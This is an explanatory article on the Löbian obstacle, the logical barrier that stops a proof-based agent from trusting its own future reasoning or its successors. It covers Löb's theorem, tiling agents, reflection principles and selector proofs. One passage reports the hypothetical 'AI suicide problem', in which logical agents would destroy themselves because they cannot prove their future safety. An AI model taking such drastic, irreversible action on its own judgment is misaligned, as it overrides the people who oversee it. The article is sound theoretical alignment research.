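# The Löbian obstacle for an agent trusting its own future reasoning

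## What does it mean to act only on proof, and what does Löb's theorem forbid?

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic about agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent may have to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached, either its own or those of a program it builds to carry on its work. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the agent cannot prove, in general, that what it will later prove is true. The problem arises even when the later reasoner uses the same axioms and rules of inference, although the agent already accepts whatever they prove.

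The problem grew out of work on programs that rewrite themselves. In a 2004 mailing-list message, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky raised an early form of it about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that changes its own code once it has proved the change to be an improvement. Yudkowsky argued that to replace its proof checker, the machine would apparently have to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. He returned to the problem in a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, summarised in the forum post *AI reflection problem*, and set it out formally with Marcello Herreshoff in the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They offered it as a test problem for theory and did not predict that the theorem would stop anyone from building AI. In his announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI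 (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky called its content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and compared it to the question of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Someone who cannot answer the chess question is confused about the game, even though answering it does not produce a working chess computer.

### Theories, proofs and the statement □φ

A formal theory T is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. One example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the natural numbers under addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction. The set theory ZFC is much stronger, and mathematicians can formalise nearly all of their ordinary work in it. A proof of φ in T is a finite list of sentences ending in φ, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a short program can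 check one. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ".

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to express facts about the proofs of a theory of arithmetic T within T itself. Every sentence and every proof is given a code number, so "the number n codes a proof of φ" becomes a statement about numbers, just like "n is divisible by 7". The sentence of T meaning that some number codes a proof of φ in T is written □φ (read "box φ"). It is easy to confuse with T ⊢ φ, which is the claim, made from outside T, that T proves φ. □φ is a sentence inside T, and T may or may not be able to prove it.

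A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. PA is sound: all its theorems hold of the natural numbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. It would be convenient to write soundness down inside T as one sentence, "every provable sentence is true". But Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, so T has no such sentence. The nearest substitute is an infinite collection with one member for each sentence φ:

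□φ → φ

Logicians call the collection of all sentences of the form "if φ is provable in T, then φ" the reflection schema for T. When T is sound, every sentence in the schema is true. Löb's theorem determines which of them T can prove.

### The rule of action

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal, G, and a null outcome, written ∅, which is the harmless result that follows if the agent does nothing. Its rule is to do b only if T proves that b leads to the goal or to the null outcome:

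do b only if T ⊢ b → (G ∨ ∅)

If the agent finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing, and the null outcome follows. For example, an agent that controls a pump and wants a tank filled may start the pump once it has proved that doing so fills the tank or leaves everything as it was. If it cannot rule out a burst pipe, it leaves the pump off. As long as T is sound, nothing the agent does under this rule will turn out worse than inaction, though it may not achieve its goal.

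Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a close variant in which success comes in degrees. Their agent has a fallback policy, a fixed default behaviour such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests other actions with proofs attached, and a simple checker checks the proofs. The agent takes a suggested action only if T proves that its expected utility (the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is at least that of the fallback. The agent should do no worse than its fallback policy, because it either follows the fallback or does something that T proves is at least as good, and what T proves is true. That last step relies on the soundness of T, and the agent's designers make it from outside T.

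In the announcement, Yudkowsky argues for requiring proof because risk accumulates as a program repeatedly rewrites itself. A program that relies on tests risks disaster with each rewrite, and an independent risk of 1 per cent, taken a hundred times, leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If the axioms are true, the hundredth proof is as reliable as the first, so proofs do not add a separate risk with each rewrite. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to changes made inside a computer chip, where events are regular enough for exact reasoning.

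Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent which reasons about its whole environment in formal logic is unrealistic. They defend the model by arguing that logic suits reasoning about source code, and they expect similar difficulties in frameworks that do not use proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tie the obstacle more narrowly to agents that must prove their actions good, and credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

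### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem states:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can therefore prove a member of the reflection schema only when it already proves φ, in which case the member follows trivially. If T cannot prove φ, it also cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true".

The theorem began as the answer to a puzzle. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a formula which expresses that this same formula is provable: is it provable or not? Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, describe the question as almost whimsical and recount the replies. Georg Kreisel answered that it depends on which formula one uses to express provability, and constructed one version that is provable and another that is refutable. Henkin objected that formulas of this sort do not really express provability. One of them amounts to "x is provable or x is equal to q", for a particular number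 q, which is a different proposition even if it holds of the same numbers. Löb then showed that Henkin's sentence is provable for every □ that meets three conditions:

- **Necessitation:** if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whenever T proves something, T also proves that it is provable.
- **Distribution:** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If an implication and its antecedent are both provable, so is the consequent.
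- **Iteration:** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. If φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

The standard way of expressing provability in PA meets all three conditions. A different coding or wording of "provable" doesn't avoid the theorem as long as the conditions hold, and a □ that violates one of them no longer supports ordinary reasoning about what follows from what, or about what a proof checker will accept.

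The proof needs one more ingredient, Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the statement that this very sentence has the property. Apply the lemma to the property "if x is provable, then φ". The result is a sentence L with

T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

Informally, L amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ, and reason as follows.

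1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of the equivalence that defines L.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)). Line 1 is a theorem, so by necessitation T proves that it is provable.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ). Distribution moves the box inside the outer arrow.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ). Distribution again, this time for the inner arrow.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L. This is iteration, applied to L.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ. Given □L, line 5 supplies □□L, and line 4 then yields □φ.
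7. T ⊢ □L → φ. Line 6 leads from □L to □φ, and the assumption leads from □φ to φ.
8. T ⊢ L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L.
9. T ⊢ □L. Line 8 is a theorem, so necessitation applies.
10. T ⊢ φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false, and do not use the assumption. The proof uses it only at line 7 and derives φ three lines later. Nothing in the argument depends on what φ is about. The result also solves Henkin's puzzle immediately. If T ⊢ H ↔ □H, then T ⊢ □H → H, and so T ⊢ H.

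The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, presents LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem in *New report* (2015). LaVictoire explains that this result from pure logic interests people who study artificial agents because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

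### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a special case

When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the schema gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, then T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

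As Fallenstein and Soares point out, Gödel's result already implies that no consistent theory can prove the whole reflection schema for itself, because the instance for 0 = 1 gives consistency. Löb's theorem is stronger because it applies to each instance separately, so T can prove the instance for a sentence only if it already proves the sentence itself. Giving up only the instance for 0 = 1 therefore does not let T keep the instances for useful sentences it does not already prove, such as "this action is safe".

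None of this casts doubt on T itself. The second incompleteness theorem limits what T can prove about itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that for many theories a conclusive argument for consistency is possible by other means. For instance, ZFC proves that PA is consistent. Adding the schema as a set of new axioms also doesn't always lead to contradiction, a point on which *AI reflection problem* expresses some puzzlement. The outcome depends on which theory □ refers to. If □ means provability in the old theory T, and T is sound, then the enlarged theory is sound too, but it has proofs that T lacks, which the new axioms do not cover. If □ means provability in the enlarged theory, Löb's theorem applies and every sentence becomes provable, including contradictions.

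### A proof in hand and a proof that merely exists

The agent can still trust individual proofs. Given a particular proof of φ, it can check each line and accept φ. It needs no reflection principle to do this, because the lines it has checked are themselves a derivation of φ in T.

For any particular candidate p, T can prove in advance that "if p is a proof of φ, then φ", as commenters on *AI reflection problem* point out. If p is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If p is not a proof of φ, T can prove that by a mechanical check, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

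If the agent knows only □φ, that some proof of φ exists, it has no particular proof to check. To get from □φ to φ, it would need a general statement covering all possible proofs, and T's ability to handle each candidate separately does not guarantee that it can prove such a statement. For example, a consistent T proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for each number n, since checking n is routine, but it does not prove "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1".

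A stranger example shows how far □φ can come apart from an actual proof. Take PA and add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Because PA cannot prove its own consistency, the enlarged theory contains no contradiction. It proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and yet for every number anyone can name, it also proves that this number does not. The added axiom is false, of course. But PA cannot refute it, so reasoning inside PA never excludes the case in which □φ holds and no readable proof stands behind it. (The reflection rule, a permission to assert φ once T has proved □φ, is a separate and weaker device than the schema.)

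### What this forbids the agent

Suppose the agent is about to leave the next choice to a successor, meaning whatever reasoner will choose the actions after the present choice, including the agent's own later self. The successor works in the same theory T and follows the same rule. By reading the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor will do b only if □(b → (G ∨ ∅)). To approve this, the agent needs the statement without the box, b → (G ∨ ∅). The successor has not found its proof yet, so the agent knows only that some proof will exist. The missing step, from the boxed statement to the unboxed one, is an instance of the reflection schema.

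By Löb's theorem, T can supply that step for every action only if it already proves that each action open to the successor leads to the goal or to the null outcome. The successor could then pick at random, and its proof checker would be pointless. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the fallback policy would have to be the worst of all possible policies. If even one available action is dangerous, a sound T cannot prove that every action leads to the goal or to the null outcome.

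In the 2004 exchange, Wei Dai suggested that a machine could adopt a faster theorem prover without proving it sound, by proving only that it accepts exactly the same theorems as the old one, which is often feasible. Yudkowsky replied that this does not show the change to be an improvement, since a machine whose program delivers painful electric shocks gains nothing by delivering them twice as fast. The machine would still need to assume that its present system works, and the difficulty was how to include that assumption without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems. The same objection applies to the agent described here. A proof that the two provers agree lets the agent go from "the successor's prover has a proof that b is safe" to "the agent's own prover has a proof that b is safe", but the agent still cannot conclude that b is safe.

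## Why does tomorrow's self count as a successor?

An agent faces the Löbian obstacle even if it never builds another agent. If it leaves its program unchanged today, a reasoner with that program will choose the next action tomorrow, and the success of today's plan depends on what that reasoner concludes. Most accounts of the obstacle instead feature an agent that builds another. The abstract of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, creating a repeating pattern, hence the word "tiling". Demski and colleagues describe tiling more broadly, as agents maintaining their properties over time.

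### Keeping the program and building a copy

Several formal models treat staying the same as one option among others. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents one such model, in which every action has two parts. The first is an ordinary action in the world, such as moving an arm. The second is the name of the policy that will choose the next action, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations. The agent must name a policy each time it acts, so an agent that does not modify itself names its current policy again.

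An agent can learn a great deal and change its behaviour while following a single policy, because the action a policy prescribes depends on the whole history so far. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which adjust their behaviour with experience, make no policy modifications in this sense. An agent can therefore be certain that its policy will be the same tomorrow without knowing what it will do.

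In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) allow the agent's next program to be identical to the current one or slightly different, perhaps because it now contains the latest observation. By that standard, an agent that merely remembers what it has seen has already become a different program. The question of trust is the same wherever one draws the line between changing and staying the same, because some program will make the next choice and the agent has to consider whether that program will choose well.

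*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) covers both an agent's later self and a new agent it builds. It places an agent at one node of a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One example is Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots move and build other robots. Its graph has a separate node for each robot at each time step, so a robot now and the same robot one step later are two nodes, and a newly built robot is a third. An agent that knows the rules of Botworld can prove that it determines which program will run at its own next node. It can prove the same about a new robot's node whenever it can build one. Soares's conditions for approving the later program apply unchanged to both nodes.

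Before an agent hands its next decision to a program P, it has to prove that whatever P does after the next observation will be no worse than some harmless alternative. The logic is the same whether P runs on the old machine or on a new one that replaces it. If the agent could prove this for itself but not for an exact copy, the reason would have to lie outside the program, such as a faulty part in the copy's machine. Such risks matter, but an unaltered agent faces risks too, including the cosmic rays, unexpected failures and interference from other agents that Soares mentions as reasons why a program may not run as intended.

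Another difference is that someone who builds another agent faces the problem of giving it the right goals more directly, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency*. But an exact copy gets its goals with the rest of the program, so building one differs in this respect from continuing to run only if the goal refers to the agent itself, as "keep this machine running" does.

The agent needs no proof to do nothing, because the rule of action has it do nothing exactly when it has found no proof. This rule is safe only if inaction is harmless, as it is with the pump. If "doing nothing" means staying switched on and deciding again tomorrow, its result depends on tomorrow's decision. A designer can still make continued operation the default, so that the agent carries on without a proof. But the agent then has no justification for carrying on, and it can no longer treat the default's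 result as known when it compares other actions with it.

The other obvious default is for the agent to switch itself off. The forum post *Vingean Reflection*, which lists open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls this the "AI suicide problem". Most logical agents with a strong safety requirement would want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. The post treats this as a test of whether an agent can trust exactly itself, rather than a slightly modified descendant.

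### AIXI and agents inside their environment

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, never has to ask whether its later self will choose well. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments. To evaluate an action today, it has to assume something about the actions that will follow. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* gives the method of evaluation in Hutter's theory in two lines:

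v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here h is a history, u(h) is its utility, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o after taking action a. The first line adds the utility of the present moment to the discounted value of the best next action. The second line averages over the observations that might follow that action, using the first line to value each resulting history. The "max" therefore recurs at every later step, so the value is calculated as if the agent will always take the best available action. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, AIXI takes as given that its future versions will maximise expected utility.

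The assumption is true for AIXI. Nothing can damage or reprogram it, because it is outside its environment, and its computing power is unlimited, so tomorrow it will carry out exactly the maximisation that today's calculation assumes. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind "dualistic". A physical machine has neither advantage. It can only approximate the maximum, and its later choices may be worse than the formula assumes. Similarly, a chess player who enters a difficult endgame expecting to play it perfectly may lose a game they could have drawn.

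Orseau and Ring drop the assumption in stages. First they let the environment modify the agent: the agent proposes its next program, and the environment produces the program that actually runs, which may be a different one. Then they let the environment carry out the agent's computations as well, as the physical world does for any real computer. The value of a sequence of programs is now

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

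where the sum runs over all programs πₜ that might come next, and ρ gives the probability that the environment turns the earlier sequence into that one. This formula contains no "max". Maximisation happens only once, when someone selects the initial program π₁ from all programs up to a certain length. From then on one program follows another with some probability, like the weather. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice.

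Fallenstein and Soares apply the same reasoning to the agent itself. An agent deciding what its next version should be is in the same position as the programmers. It has to treat that version as part of the environment and convince itself that it will behave well. This is true whether the agent radically redesigns itself or takes an action that leaves its code unchanged, and it can use the same tools to reason about both cases.

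Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent might forecast its own later actions. An "ignorant" forecast assumes that the current policy will choose all of them, even if the agent is about to install another. A "realistic" forecast uses whichever policy the agent installs. The two forecasts coincide for an agent that always keeps its current policy, so it cannot make the mistake of overlooking its own modifications. But it still needs to know something about what that policy will choose, because its forecast depends on those choices. The agents in the paper can work this out because they select actions by their exact expected values, however much calculation that takes. The main result is that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its present utility function. This result therefore concerns the preservation of goals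 and doesn't address whether an agent with limited computing power can rely on its own later reasoning.

### Two registers and a screen

This example is adapted from one by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine has two registers that can each hold a whole number. Setting both correctly earns 20 dollars, leaving them untouched earns nothing, and setting them wrongly costs 1,000 dollars. In the adapted version, the agent learns the correct numbers only tomorrow, when a screen will show their sum and product. If the screen shows 8 and 12, the correct numbers are 2 and 6.

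Today the agent can either lock the registers permanently, which guarantees a result of 0, or leave them open. If it leaves them open, the same program will read the screen tomorrow. It will write two numbers only if it finds a proof in T that doing so loses no money, and otherwise it will leave the registers alone.

Suppose first that the correct numbers lie between 1 and 10. Then there are 55 possible pairs, and so 55 possible screens. Today's agent can run its own program on each screen, see which numbers it would write, and check them by adding and multiplying. If all 55 answers are right, it has proved that leaving the registers open earns 20 dollars whatever the screen shows. The agent doesn't need to assume that its own proofs are reliable, because it has checked every answer it could give tomorrow.

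Now suppose the numbers can have up to a hundred digits each. The number of possible screens then has 200 digits, so no computer could check them all. The agent has to rely on a general fact about its program, which is that it will write x and y only if T proves that doing so loses no money. To conclude from this that the entries will lose no money, the agent would need the reflection schema, which T does not in general supply. The agent cannot rule out a loss of 1,000 dollars, so it locks the registers, even though the next day's screen may show 8 and 12, a puzzle it would have solved at once.

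Building a copy would not help. Suppose the agent can also construct a second machine with the same program, hand it the registers and switch itself off. To approve this, it has to prove that the program will never write numbers that lose money, and it has already failed to prove that about itself.

In this example, the agent could avoid the obstacle with algebra. For the screen with 8 and 12, the correct numbers are the solutions of z² − 8z + 12 = 0, and the quadratic formula solves every equation of this kind. An agent whose program applied the formula could prove today that it will always answer correctly. It could also rewrite itself to check the sum and product of its two numbers before writing them down, and prove that any answer that passes this test is right. Either way, the agent replaces trust in its later proofs with a theorem about one method. This works when the agent already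 knows a method that covers every case it may meet tomorrow, but not when tomorrow's problem needs a method it has yet to discover, or when no simple test can show whether an action is safe.

An agent that weighed probabilities would also behave differently, leaving the registers open if it put the chance of a wrong entry below 1 in 51 (about 2 per cent), the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. The proof-based agent has no such threshold, so the mere possibility of a wrong entry stops it.

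### Relying on choices the agent cannot predict

With 55 screens, the agent can use backward induction. It works out the best choice in every situation that might arise at the last decision, then works backward through the earlier ones. *Vingean Reflection* contrasts such an agent with a "Vingean agent", which can choose an action without entirely planning the actions that follow. The post suggests that any agent with limited computing power has to be Vingean.

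In a 2015 report that MIRI summarises, Fallenstein and Soares state the Vingean principle, whose name goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It says that a self-improving agent can reason about its smarter successors only in general terms, because predicting their every move would take as much intelligence as they have. An agent's design should therefore let it rely on a successor without working out the successor's exact choices in advance.

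Even if an agent leaves its program unchanged and so has no cleverer successor, tomorrow's self will know things that today's does not, because it will have made new observations and had another day to think. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be, since knowing them would make the extra minute pointless. But thinking longer only makes sense if the player expects those thoughts to aim at winning. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people visiting a new city may plan their driving route beforehand, but they do not plan their steps, and they trust their future selves to work out the rest.

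In both cases the planner relies on a general fact about the later self rather than a detailed forecast. For a proof-based agent, that fact is that its later self will act only on proofs. Today's agent can't use this fact if it can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable.

The problem does not appear in the usual theory of expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the theory assumes an agent is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that its future actions will be rational amounts to knowing which optimal policy it will follow, and it will have no thinking to do tomorrow that it could not have done today.

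### Fallenstein and Soares's derivation

Fallenstein and Soares work out exactly what an agent needs in order to approve a later reasoner of its own kind. They call their design, with its untrusted suggester and simple proof checker, a suggester-verifier agent. Today's agent has made an observation o and is considering an action a. The action covers both what the agent does in the world and the state in which it leaves itself, so it also determines the policy π′ that will choose tomorrow's action. Write f for today's fallback policy and EU(o, a) for the expected utility of taking a after observing o. The agent may take a only if

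T ⊢ EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

The agent needs only a definition of the function EU in the language of T, as long as T can prove the inequality. It does not have to calculate either side. In the register example, a is the decision to leave the registers open and f(o) is the decision to lock them, so the right-hand side is 0.

Tomorrow's reasoner is again a suggester-verifier agent. It checks proofs in a theory T′, which may or may not be the same as T, and has a fallback policy f′. With the registers, f′ is to leave them untouched. Two assumptions describe the environment. The first is that T proves

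EU(o, a) = P(∗) · U∗ + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum runs over everything the agent might observe tomorrow. P(o′) is the probability of observing o′, and EU′(o′, π′(o′)) is the expected utility of what tomorrow's reasoner then does. The term with the asterisk accounts for the probability and disutility of a breakdown, in which the machine no longer works as an agent, for example because someone has tampered with it. The equation means that action a leaves the next decision to π′ unless such a breakdown occurs.

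The second assumption concerns the two fallback policies. T must prove

P(∗) · U∗ + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

Taking action *a* today and falling back tomorrow must be at least as good as falling back today. This is easy to show for the registers. If a breakdown also leaves them untouched, then leaving them open and not touching them earns nothing, the same as locking them.

The left side of this inequality differs from the formula for EU(o, a) in only one respect: it has the fallback f′(o′) where the formula has the action π′(o′) that tomorrow's reasoner will actually take. So the agent can take a if it can prove, for every possible observation o′, that

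EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

This is where the agent reads the program of tomorrow's reasoner. The program either follows f′ or takes an action for which its checker has accepted a proof. T can therefore prove that for every o′ one of two things holds:

π′(o′) = f′(o′), or □′[EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))]

where □′ stands for provability in T′. In the first case the two sides of the required inequality are equal, and there is nothing more to show. In the second case the agent knows that the inequality is provable in T′ and needs to know that it is true. Fallenstein and Soares now assume the reflection schema: T proves □′φ → φ for every sentence φ, in a form that covers all observations and actions at once. The box comes off, and the inequality holds in both cases. Multiplying by the probabilities and adding up gives the result that the agent needs to take a.

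In effect, this is the designers' own argument for the architecture, carried out inside T. Apart from the soundness of the theory, its steps require only arithmetic, reading a program or knowing the environment. Soares works through the same proof in a causal graph and separates its conditions. Tomorrow's reasoner must be a suggester-verifier agent, its fallback must be no worse than today's, its theory must be sound, and the action must actually install that reasoner. Soares stresses that these conditions must be provable in T as well as true. The installation need not be certain, because the agent can include the chance of failure when it compares the two fallback policies. The later reasoner also need not have exactly the same architecture, as long as it either follows its fallback or acts on a proof. In a world such as Botworld, an agent that knows the rules can establish what it needs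 to about its surroundings, but it must still prove that the theory is sound.

### The same theory on both days

If the agent carries on unchanged, T′ is T, and Löb's theorem applies. For each observation o′ and each action a′, let φ(o′, a′) be the statement that a′ is at least as good as the fallback:

EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

Today's agent does not know which observation and action will come up, so the derivation needs T to prove □φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′) for every observation and action. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ(o′, a′) in every case, including for actions that tomorrow's reasoner would have no good reason to take.

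Suppose the screen shows 8 and 12 and the action is to write 3 and 5 in the registers. The sum is right, but the product is 15, so the action loses 1,000 dollars. Leaving the registers untouched earns 0. T would nevertheless prove that writing 3 and 5 is at least as good as leaving them untouched, and it would also prove the opposite by simple arithmetic. T would therefore be inconsistent, and the checker could accept a proof in favour of any action.

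If T is a theory like ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, it does not contain the schema for itself, so the derivation reaches the claim that a statement is provable but not the statement itself. Unless the agent knows something more specific about its later choices, as it does when there are only 55 screens, T does not rule out a mistake by tomorrow's reasoner, though it does not prove there will be one.

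An agent that builds a new machine can avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving the machine a weaker theory than its own. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can approve a machine that checks its proofs in PA, provided that PA can express the relevant facts about the environment. The box then refers to PA, so Löb's theorem does not block the derivation. An agent that keeps its own program also keeps its own theory, so it cannot use this method. A proof-based agent can therefore find it easier to justify replacing itself with a weaker reasoner than to justify staying as it is.

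## Can the agent rely on conclusions it proved earlier and stored?

An agent with a long task also has to rely on its past reasoning. Suppose it proved a sentence φ yesterday, such as "starting the pump fills the tank or leaves everything as it was", and wrote φ into its memory. Whether it can act on φ today depends on what else it wrote down.

If the agent kept the whole proof, it can check the proof again, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) calls the sentences p:φ → φ explicit reflection, where p:φ means "p is a proof of φ". Gödel first noticed that T proves all of them. Rechecking takes time, but the agent does not have to assume anything about its past self. If someone tampered with the stored proof, the checker will reject it unless it is still a valid proof of φ.

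### Keeping the theorem without the proof

Proofs can be very long, so the agent may save space by storing only the theorem. It knows that its program stores a sentence only after the checker has accepted a proof of it. When it finds φ in the store, it can therefore conclude that φ is provable in T, written □φ. But T does not in general prove that □φ implies φ, so an agent that acts only on what it has proved in T cannot yet act on φ.

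If □φ is true, then a proof of φ exists, and the agent can find one by checking all finite strings of symbols in order of length. The search is certain to end, but an alphabet of 20 symbols allows about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, so finding even a short proof this way is hopeless in practice. A few notes on how the proof went would help a great deal. A record of its length would remove the logical difficulty altogether, because only finitely many strings have a given length and T can check them one by one. T therefore proves that if φ has a proof of that length, then φ.

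### The reflection rule

The reflection rule spares the agent the search. It permits the agent to assert φ once it has proved □φ:

from T ⊢ □φ, infer φ.

The sentence □φ means that a proof of φ in T exists, and a short program could check such a proof. Suppose T is Σ₁-sound, meaning that it proves existence claims of this kind only when they are true. Then the rule that lets the agent infer φ once T has proved □φ adds no new theorems, because if T proves □φ, a proof of φ exists and T already proves φ. The rule only lets the agent reach φ sooner.

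Consistency alone does not make the reflection rule safe. PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and therefore also in the enlarged theory. Adding the reflection rule would then make 0 = 1 derivable.

Can T prove that the rule is safe for T? It would have to prove that whenever □φ is a theorem, φ is one too:

□□φ → □φ, for every φ.

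Let φ be 0 = 1. The claim becomes □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). Löb's theorem applies, with "a contradiction is provable" as the sentence in question, so T proves □(0 = 1), its own inconsistency. A theory that is sound about which proofs exist never does this. The version of PA with the false axiom does, and it also proves that the rule is safe, since it proves that every sentence has a proof. A theory can therefore prove that the rule is safe for itself only if the rule would lead it into contradiction.

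Designers who are convinced on grounds outside T that T is sound can still build the rule into the agent. This makes planning slightly harder because T cannot prove that the rule adds no new theorems. An agent planning in T therefore cannot even prove that what its later self concludes with the rule will be provable in T.

### Why looking back is easier than looking ahead

The rule lets the agent infer φ from □φ only when it has established □φ, not when it has supposed it. Otherwise, for any φ, the agent could suppose □φ, infer φ, and conclude □φ → φ without having established □φ. It would then have the whole reflection schema.

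This restriction hardly matters for memory. The agent finds φ in its store and adds the fact that φ is stored to its premises. From this and what it knows about its program, it derives □φ, and the rule then yields φ. The step is safe as long as T with the added premise is still sound about which proofs exist. When the agent plans, however, it can only suppose that tomorrow's store will contain φ, and it has to consider this for every φ that its later self might prove. It needs a general statement covering all these cases, which the rule does not supply.

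A result by Nogina, which Gadsby reports, makes the difference precise. Suppose the stored record p is a proof of □φ instead of φ. If T is sound about which proofs exist, it proves p:□φ → φ for every p and every φ. If p is not a proof of □φ, T can confirm that by a mechanical check. If p is a proof of □φ, then φ has a proof in T. So the agent can deal with each record as it arrives. But Gadsby shows that T cannot prove in advance that this will always be possible, even when φ is a contradiction.

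### Selector proofs

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, defends case-by-case trust as a legitimate way for a theory to verify itself. Mathematicians often prove infinitely many theorems at once by giving a recipe. For any formula X, for instance, PA proves that X is equivalent to ¬¬X, and a single routine can write out the proof for whichever X one chooses. Artemov calls such a routine, together with a proof that it always works, a selector proof. For a series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, it consists of a computable function s and a proof in T that

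for every x, s(x) is a proof of F(x).

To prove PA consistent in this sense, let F(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for all its sentences. Given a derivation d, Artemov's routine finds the complexity of the formulas in d and chooses a definition of truth that covers them all. It then writes a proof that the axioms used in d are true by this definition and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so every line of d is true. Since 0 = 1 is false by the same definition, d does not end in 0 = 1. PA proves that the routine succeeds for every d. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the construction to the set theory ZF.

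Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. For any n, the routine produces a proof s(n), and explicit reflection leads from that proof to F(n). An earlier paper by Artemov, *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), contrasts this with proving only that every F(x) is provable, without giving the proofs. Getting from that result to the individual F(n) requires assuming that PA is sound about which proofs exist, just as with the reflection rule. This suggests that an agent short of memory can compromise by discarding a long proof and keeping a short routine that provably rebuilds it.

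Artemov goes further and argues that PA can establish its own consistency, even though it cannot prove Gödel's consistency sentence. That sentence states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. PA cannot single out the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so within PA "no number" also covers the extra elements of non-standard models, which are unintended structures that satisfy PA's axioms. Real proofs are finite and have ordinary numbers as codes, so he concludes that Gödel's sentence is stronger than consistency. In his view, this removes a supposed logical barrier to automated provers and AI systems that verify themselves.

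The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck objected in 2019 that this kind of consistency is too easy to prove. For every n, a consistent T proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" by calculation, and an inconsistent T proves it because it proves everything. The claim that T proves all these sentences is therefore true of inconsistent theories too, and a weak theory of arithmetic can prove it even of PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had mistaken a notion the original paper rejected for the one it proposed. Heck answered in the same exchange that the original paper's argument is simply an informal proof of the rejected notion.

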